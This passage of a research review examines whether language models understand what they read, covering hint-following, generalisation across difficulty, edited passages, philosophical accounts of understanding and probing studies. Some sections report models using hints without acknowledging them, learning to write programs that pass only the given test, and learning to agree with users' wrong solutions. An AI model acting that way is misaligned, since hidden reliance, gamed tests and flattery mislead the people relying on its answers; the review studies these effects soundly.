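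The wrong hints had a surprisingly large effect. ChatGPT-5 answered 92% of the questions correctly without a hint, but a single false sentence cut its accuracy to 26% at most. With 100 questions, each wrong-hint figure is uncertain by about 8 points either way, far less than the drop. But a person might also accept an answer printed on an exam paper, and the prompt gave no reason to doubt the hint. Following it is poor judgement rather than a failure to understand the sentence. All three models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

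Less direct hints have less influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with six kinds of hint and counted how often a model changed its answer to the hinted option. The averages ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, with DeepSeek-R1 at 41.2%. Hints that only rearranged the options had the least effect. These rates are lower than those for the medical questions partly because *Lie to Me* counted only changes to the hinted option, while Afolabi and colleagues counted every choice of it. The models and questions also differed.

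Models often leave the hint out of their explanations. Among the medical answers, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned it, and Claude mentioned a wrong hint about half the time. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) reports a similar pattern in mathematics. When the prompt stated the right answer, the models' accuracy rose, most of all on problems that were hard for them without the hint, but they often acknowledged the hint less than 10% of the time. When the hint was an equation, they acknowledged it more than 80% of the time.

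### Does it matter who gives the hint?

A careful reader would give more weight to a hint from a reliable source. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested whether three small models do the same, using Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B. They added a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to four-option general-knowledge questions, and replaced the professor with a friend or a dog in other prompts. For each model, they used 800 combinations of a question and a hinted option, and sampled 200 to 500 answers to each prompt to estimate the probability of every option.

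They measured the effect in log-odds. If $p$ is the probability that the model chooses the hinted option, the shift caused by the hint is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_{\text{hint}}}{1-p_{\text{hint}}} - \log\frac{p_{\text{no hint}}}{1-p_{\text{no hint}}}$$

A shift of 1 would raise a probability from 25% to 48%, or from 90% to 96%. On average, the shift was about the same whether the starting probability was low or fairly high. The probabilities of the other three options stayed nearly the same relative to one another. So a hint shifts the option it names by a roughly fixed amount on average, although the shift is much larger for some questions than for others.

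The professor had the largest effect, but the friend and the dog had almost the same effect as each other. In one answer, Qwen wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

The researchers also told Qwen and Gemma how accurate the source was. There is a right amount of influence in this case. Suppose that the source is correct with probability $r$ and otherwise names one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, the shift should then be

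$$\Delta = \log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

This is about 1.9 for a source that is right 70% of the time, zero for one that is right 25% of the time, and negative for any less accurate source. If a source is never right, the option it names must be wrong. But both models became substantially more likely to choose the hinted option even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or 0%.

They did much better with plain negation. The hint "the answer is not (X)" made them less likely to choose X. The neural readers failed on the corresponding version of RACE (Q2), where a hint ruling out the wrong options lowered every score. So even small current models can use plain negation, but they don't work out that they should also rule out an answer given by a source with zero accuracy. Larger models may well manage that step.

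### Easier questions that still have to be answered

The hinted-training result may not mean that training on easy material generally fails to prepare a model for hard material, because the hinted passages give away the answer. A third-grade science question is easier than a college one, but answering it still takes some knowledge of science.

Hase and colleagues studied easier questions of this ordinary sort. They gave pretrained models either easy or hard examples and tested them on hard questions. Their measure is the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy ones also provide:

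$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

Each term is accuracy on the hard questions after easy examples, hard examples or no examples. The main results come from Llama-2-70B, a language model from 2023:

| Collection | Easy examples | Hard questions | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | grades 3–5 | grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | high school | college | 97% ± 59 |
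| GSM8k, mathematics word problems | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |
| StrategyQA, general knowledge | 1–2 facts to combine | 4–5 facts | 72% ± 93 |

Easy examples closed 70 to 100% of the gap on every difficulty measure in the main results, but only the ARC figure is precise. The 95% interval for StrategyQA runs from below zero to well over 100%, so that result alone is compatible with no benefit from easy examples. The researchers got similar results with other models and training methods, which makes the overall pattern more credible than most of the separate figures.

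The same calculation can be applied to the hinted-training experiment, with chance level as the score without training. The Stanford reader recovers (27.04 − 25) / (43.30 − 25), or 11%, and Mnemonic Reader recovers the most, 26%. Always choosing the longest option would recover over 20%. The contrast with the table is striking, but it reflects two differences: the language models had extensive pretraining, and they still had to answer their easy questions.

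The models in the table also learned very little from the examples. They were given only eight or ten in the prompt, and their parameters didn't change. When Hase and colleagues fine-tuned a model, they used 160 questions and updated its parameters about 12 times, whereas the neural readers were trained on almost 88,000 questions. Llama-2-70B got 86% of the ARC questions right with no examples and 92% with ten.

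Hase and colleagues therefore think that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, and they don't claim that the examples teach new skills. To check whether the examples only showed the format of the task, they tried trivially simple questions in the same format. Accuracy on hard questions varied with the difficulty of the examples, so the format can't have been the only factor. There was some sign of a limit, as the share recovered on college questions fell from 74% with eighth-grade science examples to 57% with third-grade ones.

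### When the gap in difficulty grows

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are more pessimistic. They ranked questions by how hard language models find them, using results from several thousand models and *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. In the version they used, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

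$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $\beta_i$ the question's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance. Fitting this formula to all the results gives every question a difficulty score.

Kordi and colleagues used six collections of questions, including ARC and GSM8k, which Hase and colleagues had also used. Kordi's team sorted the questions in each collection by this score and divided them into ten equal groups. They fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and at large gaps some models did worse than before fine-tuning. For instance, after training on the easiest questions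 of MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 did well on slightly harder ones but much worse on the harder half.

Part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues comes from the meaning of "hard". People and models often find different questions hard. The number of reasoning steps correlated at 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8k, but at −0.08 on another mathematics collection. Kordi and colleagues argue that a set of questions chosen as hard for people therefore contains many that are easy for models, which would make training on easy questions look more effective than it is.

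The two papers also measure different things. One reports the share of the gain from training on hard questions that training on easy ones recovers, while Kordi and colleagues report the gain over no training. If both kinds of training raise a score by one point, the share recovered is 100%, but the gain is only one point. On ARC, Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from any group, which is compatible with the 96% in the table above. The cases where training lowered scores are harder to reconcile with it. Some of the variation between groups may be noise, because they used a single random seed and some groups were small, with 117 questions each for ARC and about 76 for the smallest collection.

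They also found that training on hard questions often failed to help with easy ones and sometimes made the results worse, even though the models could answer many of the questions before any fine-tuning. The neural readers trained on RACE's high-school questions similarly did no better on the middle-school ones, so that result may not be a sign that they hadn't learned to read.

### Hints that leave some of the work

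Training on material that contains part of the answer can help a pretrained model. In a mathematics example from their work on reinforcement learning, Xia and colleagues contrast a hint that suggests a step the model might have thought of ("Try factoring the left-hand side") with one that does the step for it by stating the factors.

They compared several ways of training Qwen2.5-7B on the same 15,000 problems, always testing it without hints. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks was 37.8% before training and 41.1% after training without hints. Training with hints selected only for leading to some successful attempts raised the average to 42.7%, and selecting them for low reliance as well raised it to 44.2%. The low-reliance hints were shorter and more general. For one geometry problem, the low-reliance hint was an 18-word suggestion to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it,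 while the other hint set up the coordinates and equations in 108 words. The longer hint led to success more often during training (38% of attempts against 13%).

The differences are modest, and the researchers reported each model at the point in training where it scored best on the benchmarks, which inflates the scores somewhat. But *QuestA* (2025) found an effect in the same direction when it used partial solutions as hints. When tested on hard problems without hints, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had trained with them did better than one that had trained on the same problems without them.

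### Training on complete answers

Training on complete answers is closer to the hinted exam. *Inoculation Prompting* describes an experiment in which Gemma 2B, a small pretrained model, learned from greatest-common-divisor problems. In every training prompt, a user proposed the correct solution, and the model learned to praise the user, agree and then work through the problem. Agreeing was always right, as copying was on the hinted exam. The researchers then tested the model with no proposed solution and with wrong ones.

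Training on this data made the model inclined to agree even with wrong solutions. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), which uses similar data, describes the same effect and credits its discovery to Azarbal and colleagues (2025). A pretrained model can therefore learn the easy rule from data that supply the answer, even though it has other abilities. But the data also included worked solutions, so the model directly practiced the skill, which the hinted exam never required.

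In another experiment from *Inoculation Prompting*, copying the supplied answer replaced the skill more completely. Each prompt described a programming task and gave one test case with its expected result. The training answer was a program that just returned that result, so it passed that test but failed on other inputs. Qwen-2-7B learned to write such programs.

The researchers then told the model during training that the code should work only on the given test case, and dropped this instruction at test time. With two of the four wordings they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before fine-tuning, although every program in the fine-tuning data was a cheat. They think it learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the data without learning to cheat in general. Practice in the format of the task may have been enough to raise its score, because it started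 as a base model, which has been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. It probably didn't learn to solve programming problems from the cheats.

The method is also sensitive to wording. In the experiment with divisors, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. The notice at the start of each hinted passage therefore may not keep a pretrained model from learning to rely on the hint.

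Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues suggest that training of this kind may explain why language models follow hints from unreliable sources. They trained a very small network on 800 invented questions with two sources of hints, one informative and one uninformative. They then rewarded the network equally for following either source. It became much more likely to follow the uninformative source, although the informative one kept a stronger effect. Its answers to questions without hints also changed substantially. The researchers could not establish that such training was the cause in real language models because they had no access to those models' training history.

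A few misleading examples in the prompt seem to do much less harm than training on many of them. Afolabi and colleagues showed their three commercial models three solved medical questions in which the answer was always option B. On new questions where B was wrong, the models chose it only 1 or 2% of the time. A neural reader trained on thousands of such examples would presumably have learned to choose B. But three examples are weak evidence for a rule, and the models could already answer most of the questions correctly.

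### Passages changed by real editors

The distracting sentences of Jia and Liang were written to mislead, and few real passages contain anything like them. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used ordinary Wikipedia edits instead. Many reading-comprehension collections take their passages from Wikipedia, which keeps every earlier version of an article. They replaced passages with edited versions and kept only the questions whose recorded answers still appeared in the new text.

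On SQuAD, these edits lowered the overall scores of BERT, RoBERTa and similar models by only 0.2 to 1.5% of their original values. A single distracting sentence had lowered the scores of the 2017 models by almost 29 points on average. The newer models differ from the older ones in many ways, but the main reason for the contrast is probably that most of the edits have nothing to do with the question.

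Wu and colleagues therefore searched for the edits that did cause errors in the BERT family and used these to build two harder tests. Larger language models also lost accuracy on them:

| Model | First test, before and after the edits (%) | Second test, before and after the edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 → 85.9 | 80.1 → 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.3 → 81.6 | 80.5 → 74.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 → 73.9 | 61.3 → 55.4 |
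| Gemma 7B | 82.1 → 68.4 | 60.0 → 57.0 |

On the first test, which has 234 questions, GPT-4o's drop amounts to 17 fewer correct answers. The second test includes questions that can't be answered from the passage.

Faulty questions may explain some of these losses. People checked 210 edited passages that had misled at least one BERT-family model and judged that 14% no longer allowed a reader to find the right answer. If the harder tests contain a similar share, faulty questions could account for much of GPT-4o's loss. They are less likely to explain the whole difference between models, because all the models answered the same questions and Llama lost almost twice as many points as GPT-4o on the first test.

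Where an edit was made mattered more than its purpose. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in only 34.5% of answerable questions where a model went from right to wrong, compared with 71.5% of those where all the models stayed right. Corrections and improvements to the text caused errors about as readily as vandalism did. This would be expected if the models depend partly on the exact wording of the relevant sentence, though people also make more mistakes when that sentence changes.

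The researchers then applied edits to seven other collections and tested 13 open models. The average loss ranged from 3.9% on yes-or-no questions to 22.2% on DROP, a collection that requires counting, sorting and arithmetic. The DROP figure needs some caution because an edit can change the numbers in a calculation but leave the old answer in the passage, for example when that answer is a small number that also appears elsewhere. A model that reads the new passage correctly would then lose the point.

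Current models can also answer when part of the text is missing. Afolabi and colleagues took the details in each medical question that a model had mentioned in its explanation and blanked them out one at a time. Only about one removal in ten changed the answer, and average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points. The remaining details may often have been enough for a diagnosis, so this doesn't prove that the models didn't use the removed details. But it does give reason to doubt that their explanations show which parts of the text they needed.

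Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues placed misleading hints in a quoted excerpt and told the models not to trust the excerpt. The warning reduced the hints' influence but did not eliminate it.

Training on edited passages helps somewhat. When Wu and colleagues added edited versions to the training data, the F1 of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, rose from 78.5% to 81.5% on the edited passages of the first harder test. Its F1 on the original passages was 91.8%, so most of the gap remained. They tried this only on models of the BERT family. The strongest model they tested without retraining was the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so their figures are a poor guide to how the best current systems handle altered passages.

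## Deciding what the results say about understanding

Current models answer most reading questions correctly, and the neural readers of 2019 got most of them wrong. Neither fact settles whether a model understands what it reads. Parikh and colleagues reached their negative conclusion by an argument with three premises:

1. A reader that understands language does much better on an easier version of an exam than on the original.
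2. The five neural readers did hardly any better on the easy versions.
3. After training on the hinted exam, they answered nearly all new hinted questions correctly but scored close to chance on the original exam.

They conclude that the readers only match patterns in their training data and have no understanding of language.

### Checking the premises

The claim about easier exams is hard to deny when people take the exam, but it may not hold for neural networks. People know a language before they sit a reading exam, and they know what hints are for. A network trained on ordinary exam questions has never come across a passage that states the answer to its question, so it could have some skill at following stories and still not treat the sentence with the answer as special. "Easier" also means easier for people, and people and models often find different questions hard.

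Parikh and colleagues present their test only as a measure of how closely a model behaves like a person. A model that improves on easier questions would be "closer to behaving like humans than otherwise". A model that fails the test therefore behaves unlike a person, but concluding that it lacks understanding requires a further inference. That inference is most convincing for the versions that add a plain statement of the answer, because even a little skill at reading single sentences should have helped. The gains of at most two points are good evidence that the models read poorly, but weaker evidence that they couldn't read at all.

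The other two premises are roughly accurate. The exceptions are that the readers improved when the answer replaced the passage and when they had fewer options, but neither improvement shows that they read much. After hinted training, they beat chance by a small margin, about the same as they would by always choosing the longest option.

The weak point is the step to the conclusion. How far a result supports a conclusion $C$ depends on how much more likely the result would be if $C$ were true than if it were false:

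$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{not } C \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid C)}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

If $C$ is the claim that the readers trained on hints could not read the original exam, the first fraction on the right is very large, because a network that could read the exam would hardly ever score 28%. If $C$ is instead the claim that such networks cannot *learn* to read, the fraction is close to 1, because even a network that could learn to read would probably have learned only to copy when trained on this data. The result should therefore barely change anyone's confidence in the second claim.

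### Four possible conclusions

The narrowest conclusion is that these networks, as trained, did not use reading comprehension to answer the original exam. The evidence for this is about as strong as single training runs can provide.

The claim that networks of this design cannot learn to read is much stronger, and there is some evidence against it. BiDAF learned to recognise paraphrases when its training questions required that, and it recovered most of its accuracy when Ko and colleagues stopped rewarding a shortcut. But none of the five models scored above about 44% on RACE, and a model might reach that score from the answer options alone. It is still unknown whether any training set could have taught such a network to follow a school story.

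Some neural networks can learn to read, at least if reading means answering new questions about new passages. RoBERTa scored 85.6% on an exam written after its release. Anyone who denies that it understands must mean more by "understanding" than answering such questions correctly.

Finally, no experiment on a particular model could establish that learning patterns rules out understanding, because that is a claim about concepts. Parikh and colleagues don't argue for it, but they treat pattern matching and understanding as alternatives. Someone who knows that "he" usually refers to a man mentioned shortly before knows a pattern, and so does someone who knows that the answer is always in the last sentence. The difference is that the first pattern is useful in almost any English text, while the second is useful only in the hinted exam.

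Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, defend a similar view. They hold that understanding consists in grasping connections, and that knowing what task a model was trained on reveals little about how the model performs it. One of their examples is *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples, seems to make no progress for a long time and then abruptly starts to get new examples right, usually while its internal workings become simpler. The network learns patterns throughout, but it finds one that covers the whole task only late in training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) also rejects both the idea that these models think like humans and the idea that they understand nothing. It recommends asking which concrete tasks a system performs reliably.

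### What "understanding" might mean

Researchers and philosophers use the word in at least five senses. If one of the readers had understood language in a given sense, the hinted-training experiment should have come out as follows:

| Sense of "understanding" | Expected result after hinted training |
|---|---|
| Reliable answers when the text changes | The score stays well above chance without the hints |
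| An internal model of the situation described | The network can tell where things are, what happened first and why, with or without hints |
| Right answers for the right reasons | Without a hint, the answers depend on the relevant part of the story |
| A link from words to things in the world | No particular result, since exam scores don't test for the link |
| Something that behaviour cannot establish | No score, however high, would be proof |

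The experiment therefore bears mainly on the first three senses. The models clearly failed the test of reliability. The usual objection is that this standard has no natural limit, because any reader will fail if the text changes enough. People also lose a few points when distracting sentences are added. A sensible limit is to count only changes that leave people's scores roughly the same, and removing a hint from a school exam is surely such a change for anyone who can already read.

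### A model of the situation

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* that a test should start from what a reader ought to know after reading, rather than from questions that look difficult. Drawing on psychological research, they list four kinds of knowledge for stories: where people and things are, what happens in what order, what causes what, and why people act as they do.

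A reader of the stamp story should know that Alice Brown gives the letter back before Sir Rowland Hill pays for it. Dunietz and colleagues treat a "why" question as a contrast between what happened and what might have happened instead. Alice returned the letter rather than pay because paying would have cost her money and she would have learned nothing new. She already knew from the signs on the envelope that Tom was well and had found work. School exams seldom include questions about such things when pupils find them obvious, so a good exam score doesn't show that a machine knows them.

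They wrote 201 questions of this kind about two RACE stories. The questions form 98 groups, each asking for the same information in different words. Many of the wrong options reuse words from the passage. They gave the questions to XLNet, a pretrained model that scored 81.75% on RACE after training on it:

| | XLNet | Chance | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 37% | 15% | 96% |
| Whole groups answered correctly | 20% | 4% | 93% |

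If XLNet's answers to two wordings of a question were unrelated, it would get both right about 14% of the time ($0.37^2$). The actual figure is only 6 points higher, with a standard error of about 4 points. Getting one wording right was therefore a poor predictor of getting the other right. One would expect a stronger relationship if XLNet had based both answers on an understanding of the situation.

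The test has its own weaknesses. It covers only two stories, and one person drafted the questions. When a question had more than four options, they were split into several smaller sets, and XLNet had to choose the right answer in every set. XLNet also dates from 2019, so its scores can't be used to judge present-day models. But the 59-point gap between XLNet and people is too large for these weaknesses to explain easily. It also means a neural reader could have scored 80% on RACE and still lacked understanding in this sense.

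The main objection to this definition is that people often don't build such a model either. A pupil who skips to the last sentence of a hinted passage learns nothing about Alice Brown, but nobody would conclude that the pupil can't read. The definition is more plausible if it describes what a reader can do when a question requires it. A second objection is that a machine might extract the right facts by a crude rule that happens to work on the test stories.

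### Right answers for the right reasons

That second objection comes from Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*. They consider terms like "reading comprehension" misleading for current systems, and note that teachers treat understanding as a matter of degree. They propose replacing the yes-or-no question with three conditions for human-level competence at a task. The system must perform the task correctly, rely mainly on information that a competent person would also find relevant, and continue to do so when the material changes in ways that wouldn't trouble such a person.

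A system can meet the relevance condition without reasoning as people do. It could use a pattern nobody had noticed, provided that experts would accept the pattern as relevant once they saw it. Correct options in RACE tend to contain the word "and", but experts would not accept that pattern as relevant.

The readers trained on hints may meet this condition on the hinted exam, because they presumably get their answers from the closing sentence, where a competent pupil would also look. They fail only when the hints are removed. The case against them therefore rests on the condition about changed material, and testing their reasons on the hinted exam alone would not have exposed the problem.

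Ray Choudhury and colleagues tested five pretrained models on two skills by changing the text so that the right answer also changed. For questions that depend on working out who a pronoun refers to, they inserted a sentence by hand that made a different person the answer. For comparisons, they replaced "Which film came out earlier?" with "Which film came out later?" They also tried opposites that the model had not seen in training. The F1 scores of three of the models, in percent, were:

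| | RoBERTa, large | BERT, large | BERT, small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, original | 92.0 | 86.2 | 67.2 |
| Pronouns, changed | 70.7 | 50.8 | 29.4 |
| Comparisons, original | 99.4 | 98.9 | 68.2 |
| Comparisons, familiar opposite | 98.9 | 93.1 | 45.3 |
| Comparisons, new opposite | 77.2 | 68.7 | 57.1 |

Swapping "earlier" for "later" reverses the answer, so RoBERTa must have been using that word. It did much worse with opposites that were new to it. Guessing between two films is right about half the time, so 77% is about what a model would score if it knew a little over half the answers and guessed the rest. Ray Choudhury and colleagues conclude that the models learned particular words rather than the general idea of comparison. This seems a bit too harsh for the larger models, which still did clearly better than chance on new words. Describing what they learned as "partly general" would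 fit the figures better, and it is consistent with the view that understanding comes in degrees.

This definition is hard to apply in practice because somebody has to decide what counts as relevant for each type of question and then find out what the model used. Ray Choudhury and colleagues tried two methods of scoring how much each word mattered to the model, and these often gave conflicting results, much as the measures in the dispute over attention weights do.

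### Words and the world

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words with something outside language. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps the cable between two people on separate islands and learns to imitate their messages. It does well at small talk, but when one of the people asks for help against a bear, it can't give useful advice because it doesn't know what the words refer to.

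If they are right, all five neural readers lacked understanding before anyone tested them, and a perfect score on the original exam would not have changed that. Parikh and colleagues need a different notion of understanding, under which exam results can be evidence of whether a model understands.

The main reply is that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, which a model can learn from text. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) argues that grounded meaning is a requirement of particular linguistic theories and a poor standard for judging what these systems do. The reply is somewhat persuasive for the stamp question, because a person who had never seen a stamp could work out from the story who thought of using them.

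Some recent evidence favours the sceptics. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats, with 21 language models, two psychological experiments in which people listed properties of abstract concepts. The models mentioned inner states less often than people did and verbal associations more often. Their answers were much more like one another's than like people's, and larger models' answers were no closer to people's than smaller models' were. The models did reasonably well when asked to rate concepts instead of listing properties, and two of them had internal features that tracked the categories of concept. So a text-trained model may contain some of the relevant information without using it when it writes freely.

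### Understanding that no test could show

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running the right program is not enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room, following written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside take his replies for those of a Chinese speaker, but he understands no Chinese. A common reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper, of which the man is only a part. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and still not understand Chinese.

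In 1981 Ned Block argued that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its answers. He described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a given length and looks up the next one. It would pass any test of that length, yet few people would call it intelligent. One reply is that the table of replies would be too large to exist, so a real machine that passes a long and varied test must be doing something else. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how the real machine produces its answers.

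Searle and Block both argue that good answers don't prove understanding. Bad answers could still count against it, so neither argument undermines the negative verdict on the readers trained on hints. For Searle, a reader with a perfect score on both exams would understand no more than one with 28%. For Block, whether it understood would depend on what happened inside the network, which researchers can now investigate.

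### What a system knows and what it does

Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows how to conjugate the verb. Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, call what a system knows its *competence* and what it does on a given occasion its *performance*. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that comparisons of humans and machines often neglect this difference. Babies, for example, stare longer at objects that float without support, which suggests that they know something about gravity. A baby that drops its toys may do so only because it has poor control of its hands.

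Firestone wants like-for-like comparisons between people and machines and describes three ways to get them. Researchers can give machines the limits people have, give people the limits machines have, or adapt the task to each. For example, image-recognition networks, which have to choose from a fixed list of labels, confidently call certain meaningless patterns a crossword puzzle or a bagel. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.

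In another of Firestone's examples, networks classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, relying on texture where people rely on shape. After training on pictures in which texture didn't help, they relied on shape. Firestone concludes that they could have done so all along but hadn't needed to. This stretches the notion of competence a little, because the networks were able to learn to use shape but didn't know how until they were retrained.

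The same distinction matters for the neural readers. They answer in the same format on both exams and do almost perfectly on one, so the format can't explain their low score on the other. That score shows a lack of competence, unless the networks have some skill they didn't use. It doesn't show that they couldn't have acquired the competence, which is the question inoculation would address.

Fair comparisons don't always favour machines. Nine networks learned from examples to judge whether two shapes touch or whether one encloses the other, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Firestone thinks limits on performance can't explain this failure and it probably reflects a deep difference between people and the networks. A failure that persists when training and testing change is much stronger evidence than a single bad score,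 and nobody tried such changes with the hinted-training experiment.

### A pupil drilled on hints

A pupil who practised for months on exams with a hint in the last line might well stop reading the stories, since the hint would always be enough. On an ordinary exam, this pupil might at first lose some time looking for the hint. But the pupil would still know English, would notice the change and could go back to reading the stories.

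This comparison supports Parikh and colleagues on one point. Once the hints were gone, nothing else the neural readers had learned added more than a few points to their scores, which makes them different from any pupil who can read.

Comparing the pupil with the networks doesn't support a conclusion about how they learn, because the pupil learned English long before the drill and the networks started with little more than word vectors. The small language model that Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned on film reviews, with a marker on the negative ones, is a closer match for the pupil. Its accuracy fell almost to chance when the marker no longer helped, although it still had the ability to judge the reviews from their text, as the pupil would. The pupil would notice that the shortcut had failed and go back to reading, but the model didn't return to using the text on its own. A model with the right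 ability can therefore still respond differently from people when a shortcut fails.

Researchers can also overestimate human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against *anthropofabulation*, which means scoring machines against an inflated picture of human ability. Parikh and colleagues put human performance on RACE at about 90%, well above the 73% that the crowd workers scored, and they mostly assumed the human scores on the easy versions. The neural readers were far below any plausible human score, so they would still fall short of a lower human baseline, but the choice of baseline would matter more for a model that scored 75%.

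### Looking for a story inside the model

If understanding a story means building a model of the situation, researchers can look for that model inside the network. The clearest case reviewed by Beckmann and Queloz is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without a board or the rules. A single move can flip many discs to the other colour, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. Almost all the moves Othello-GPT produced were still legal, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had kept out of its training data.

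To find out whether it kept track of the board, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained *probes*, small separate networks that try to predict the state of a square from the model's internal activity. The best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Simple linear probes failed at first, when they looked for "black" and "white". They succeeded once Neel Nanda and colleagues had them look for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. Such a probe learns one direction $w_s$ in the model's activity $x$ for each possible state $s$ of a square and chooses the state with the highest score:

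$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s \,\in\, \{\text{mine},\, \text{yours},\, \text{empty}\}} \; w_s \cdot x$$

A probe this simple can't do much calculation, so the model must have computed most of the board position itself. Li and colleagues also altered the internal board, and the model's moves changed to fit the altered position. This is evidence that the model uses its internal board, since a network might contain information it never uses.

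Studies of models that read English text have found evidence similar to that from Othello. In 2021, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas gave pretrained models short texts describing changes, such as instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. Probes could often recover an object's current state, and editing the models' internal activity changed what they wrote next in predictable ways. In 2025, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied how a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters answers questions about two characters who fill containers, sometimes without seeing what the other does. They copied the model's internal activity from one story into another and found that it marks each character, object and content by its order in the text. The model later uses these marks to look up what a given character believes is in a container.

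This is roughly the kind of knowledge Dunietz and colleagues ask for, although the stories are very short and artificial. It also counts against the comparison with Block's lookup table, because the model combines parts of a story it has never seen before.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding. At the lowest level, a model has a single internal feature for a thing that texts describe in many ways. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When researchers strengthened it to ten times its normal maximum, the model identified itself as the bridge. At the next level, a model connects such features into facts and updates them, as Othello-GPT does with the board. At the highest level, it learns a principle that replaces many memorised facts. They add that crude rules still operate in the same model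 alongside these forms of understanding. So a model may track the letter through the stamp story and still choose an answer because it contains the word "and".

Nobody seems to have looked for a situation model in the five neural readers. One could train probes to tell from the Stanford reader's word vectors who is holding the letter at each point in the story. The same test should be run on a copy trained on hints and on a network with random parameters, because a probe can sometimes succeed by using clues in the words themselves. If the probes did no better on the copy trained on the ordinary exam than on the random network, that would be stronger evidence against understanding than the copy's exam score is.

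### Correct definitions and unreliable use

Newer models can explain a concept correctly and still fail to apply it, which the hinted exam doesn't test for. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models to define and then use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

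Their argument is about what exams prove. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few good questions can rule out every misunderstanding a person is likely to have. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a *keystone*. If $f^*$ is the correct interpretation of a concept and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people actually have, then a keystone $S$ satisfies

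$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

A model may interpret a concept in a way outside $F_h$, and so answer the same questions correctly while misunderstanding the concept. Similarly, on RACE, teachers can infer from a high score that a pupil reads well because pupils have few other ways to get one, but a model can answer many questions correctly from the answer options alone.

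The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that required producing an example and 40% of those that required editing one. They were wrong about whether something was an example about 27% of the time, a score of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing.

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human scores. The objection is a good one, because Mancoridis and colleagues checked only informally that the tasks weren't too hard for people, and without human scores we can't tell how much of the 40% is specific to machines. The post also argues that the scaling inflates the figures, and halves all of them. Halving is right for the yes-or-no decisions but wrong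 for producing and editing examples, where the published 40% was never scaled. Even so, the post accepts the results as some evidence that these models generalise badly, and doubts that people who know a definition would fail nearly as often.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models produce an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judge whether it was one. GPT-4o's two answers disagreed about 32% of the time and o3-mini's about 1.5%, so language models can differ widely in how consistently they use concepts.

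*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a follow-up study, gives reason for caution about treating consistency as a sign of understanding. It tested ten models, most of them newer, on 491 concepts, and included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging a single example they had produced, but only 0.60 when judging their own lists of examples. The more consistent models also repeated more of a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After allowing for medical knowledge, an increase of 0.1 in consistency went with about 12% higher odds of a mistake.

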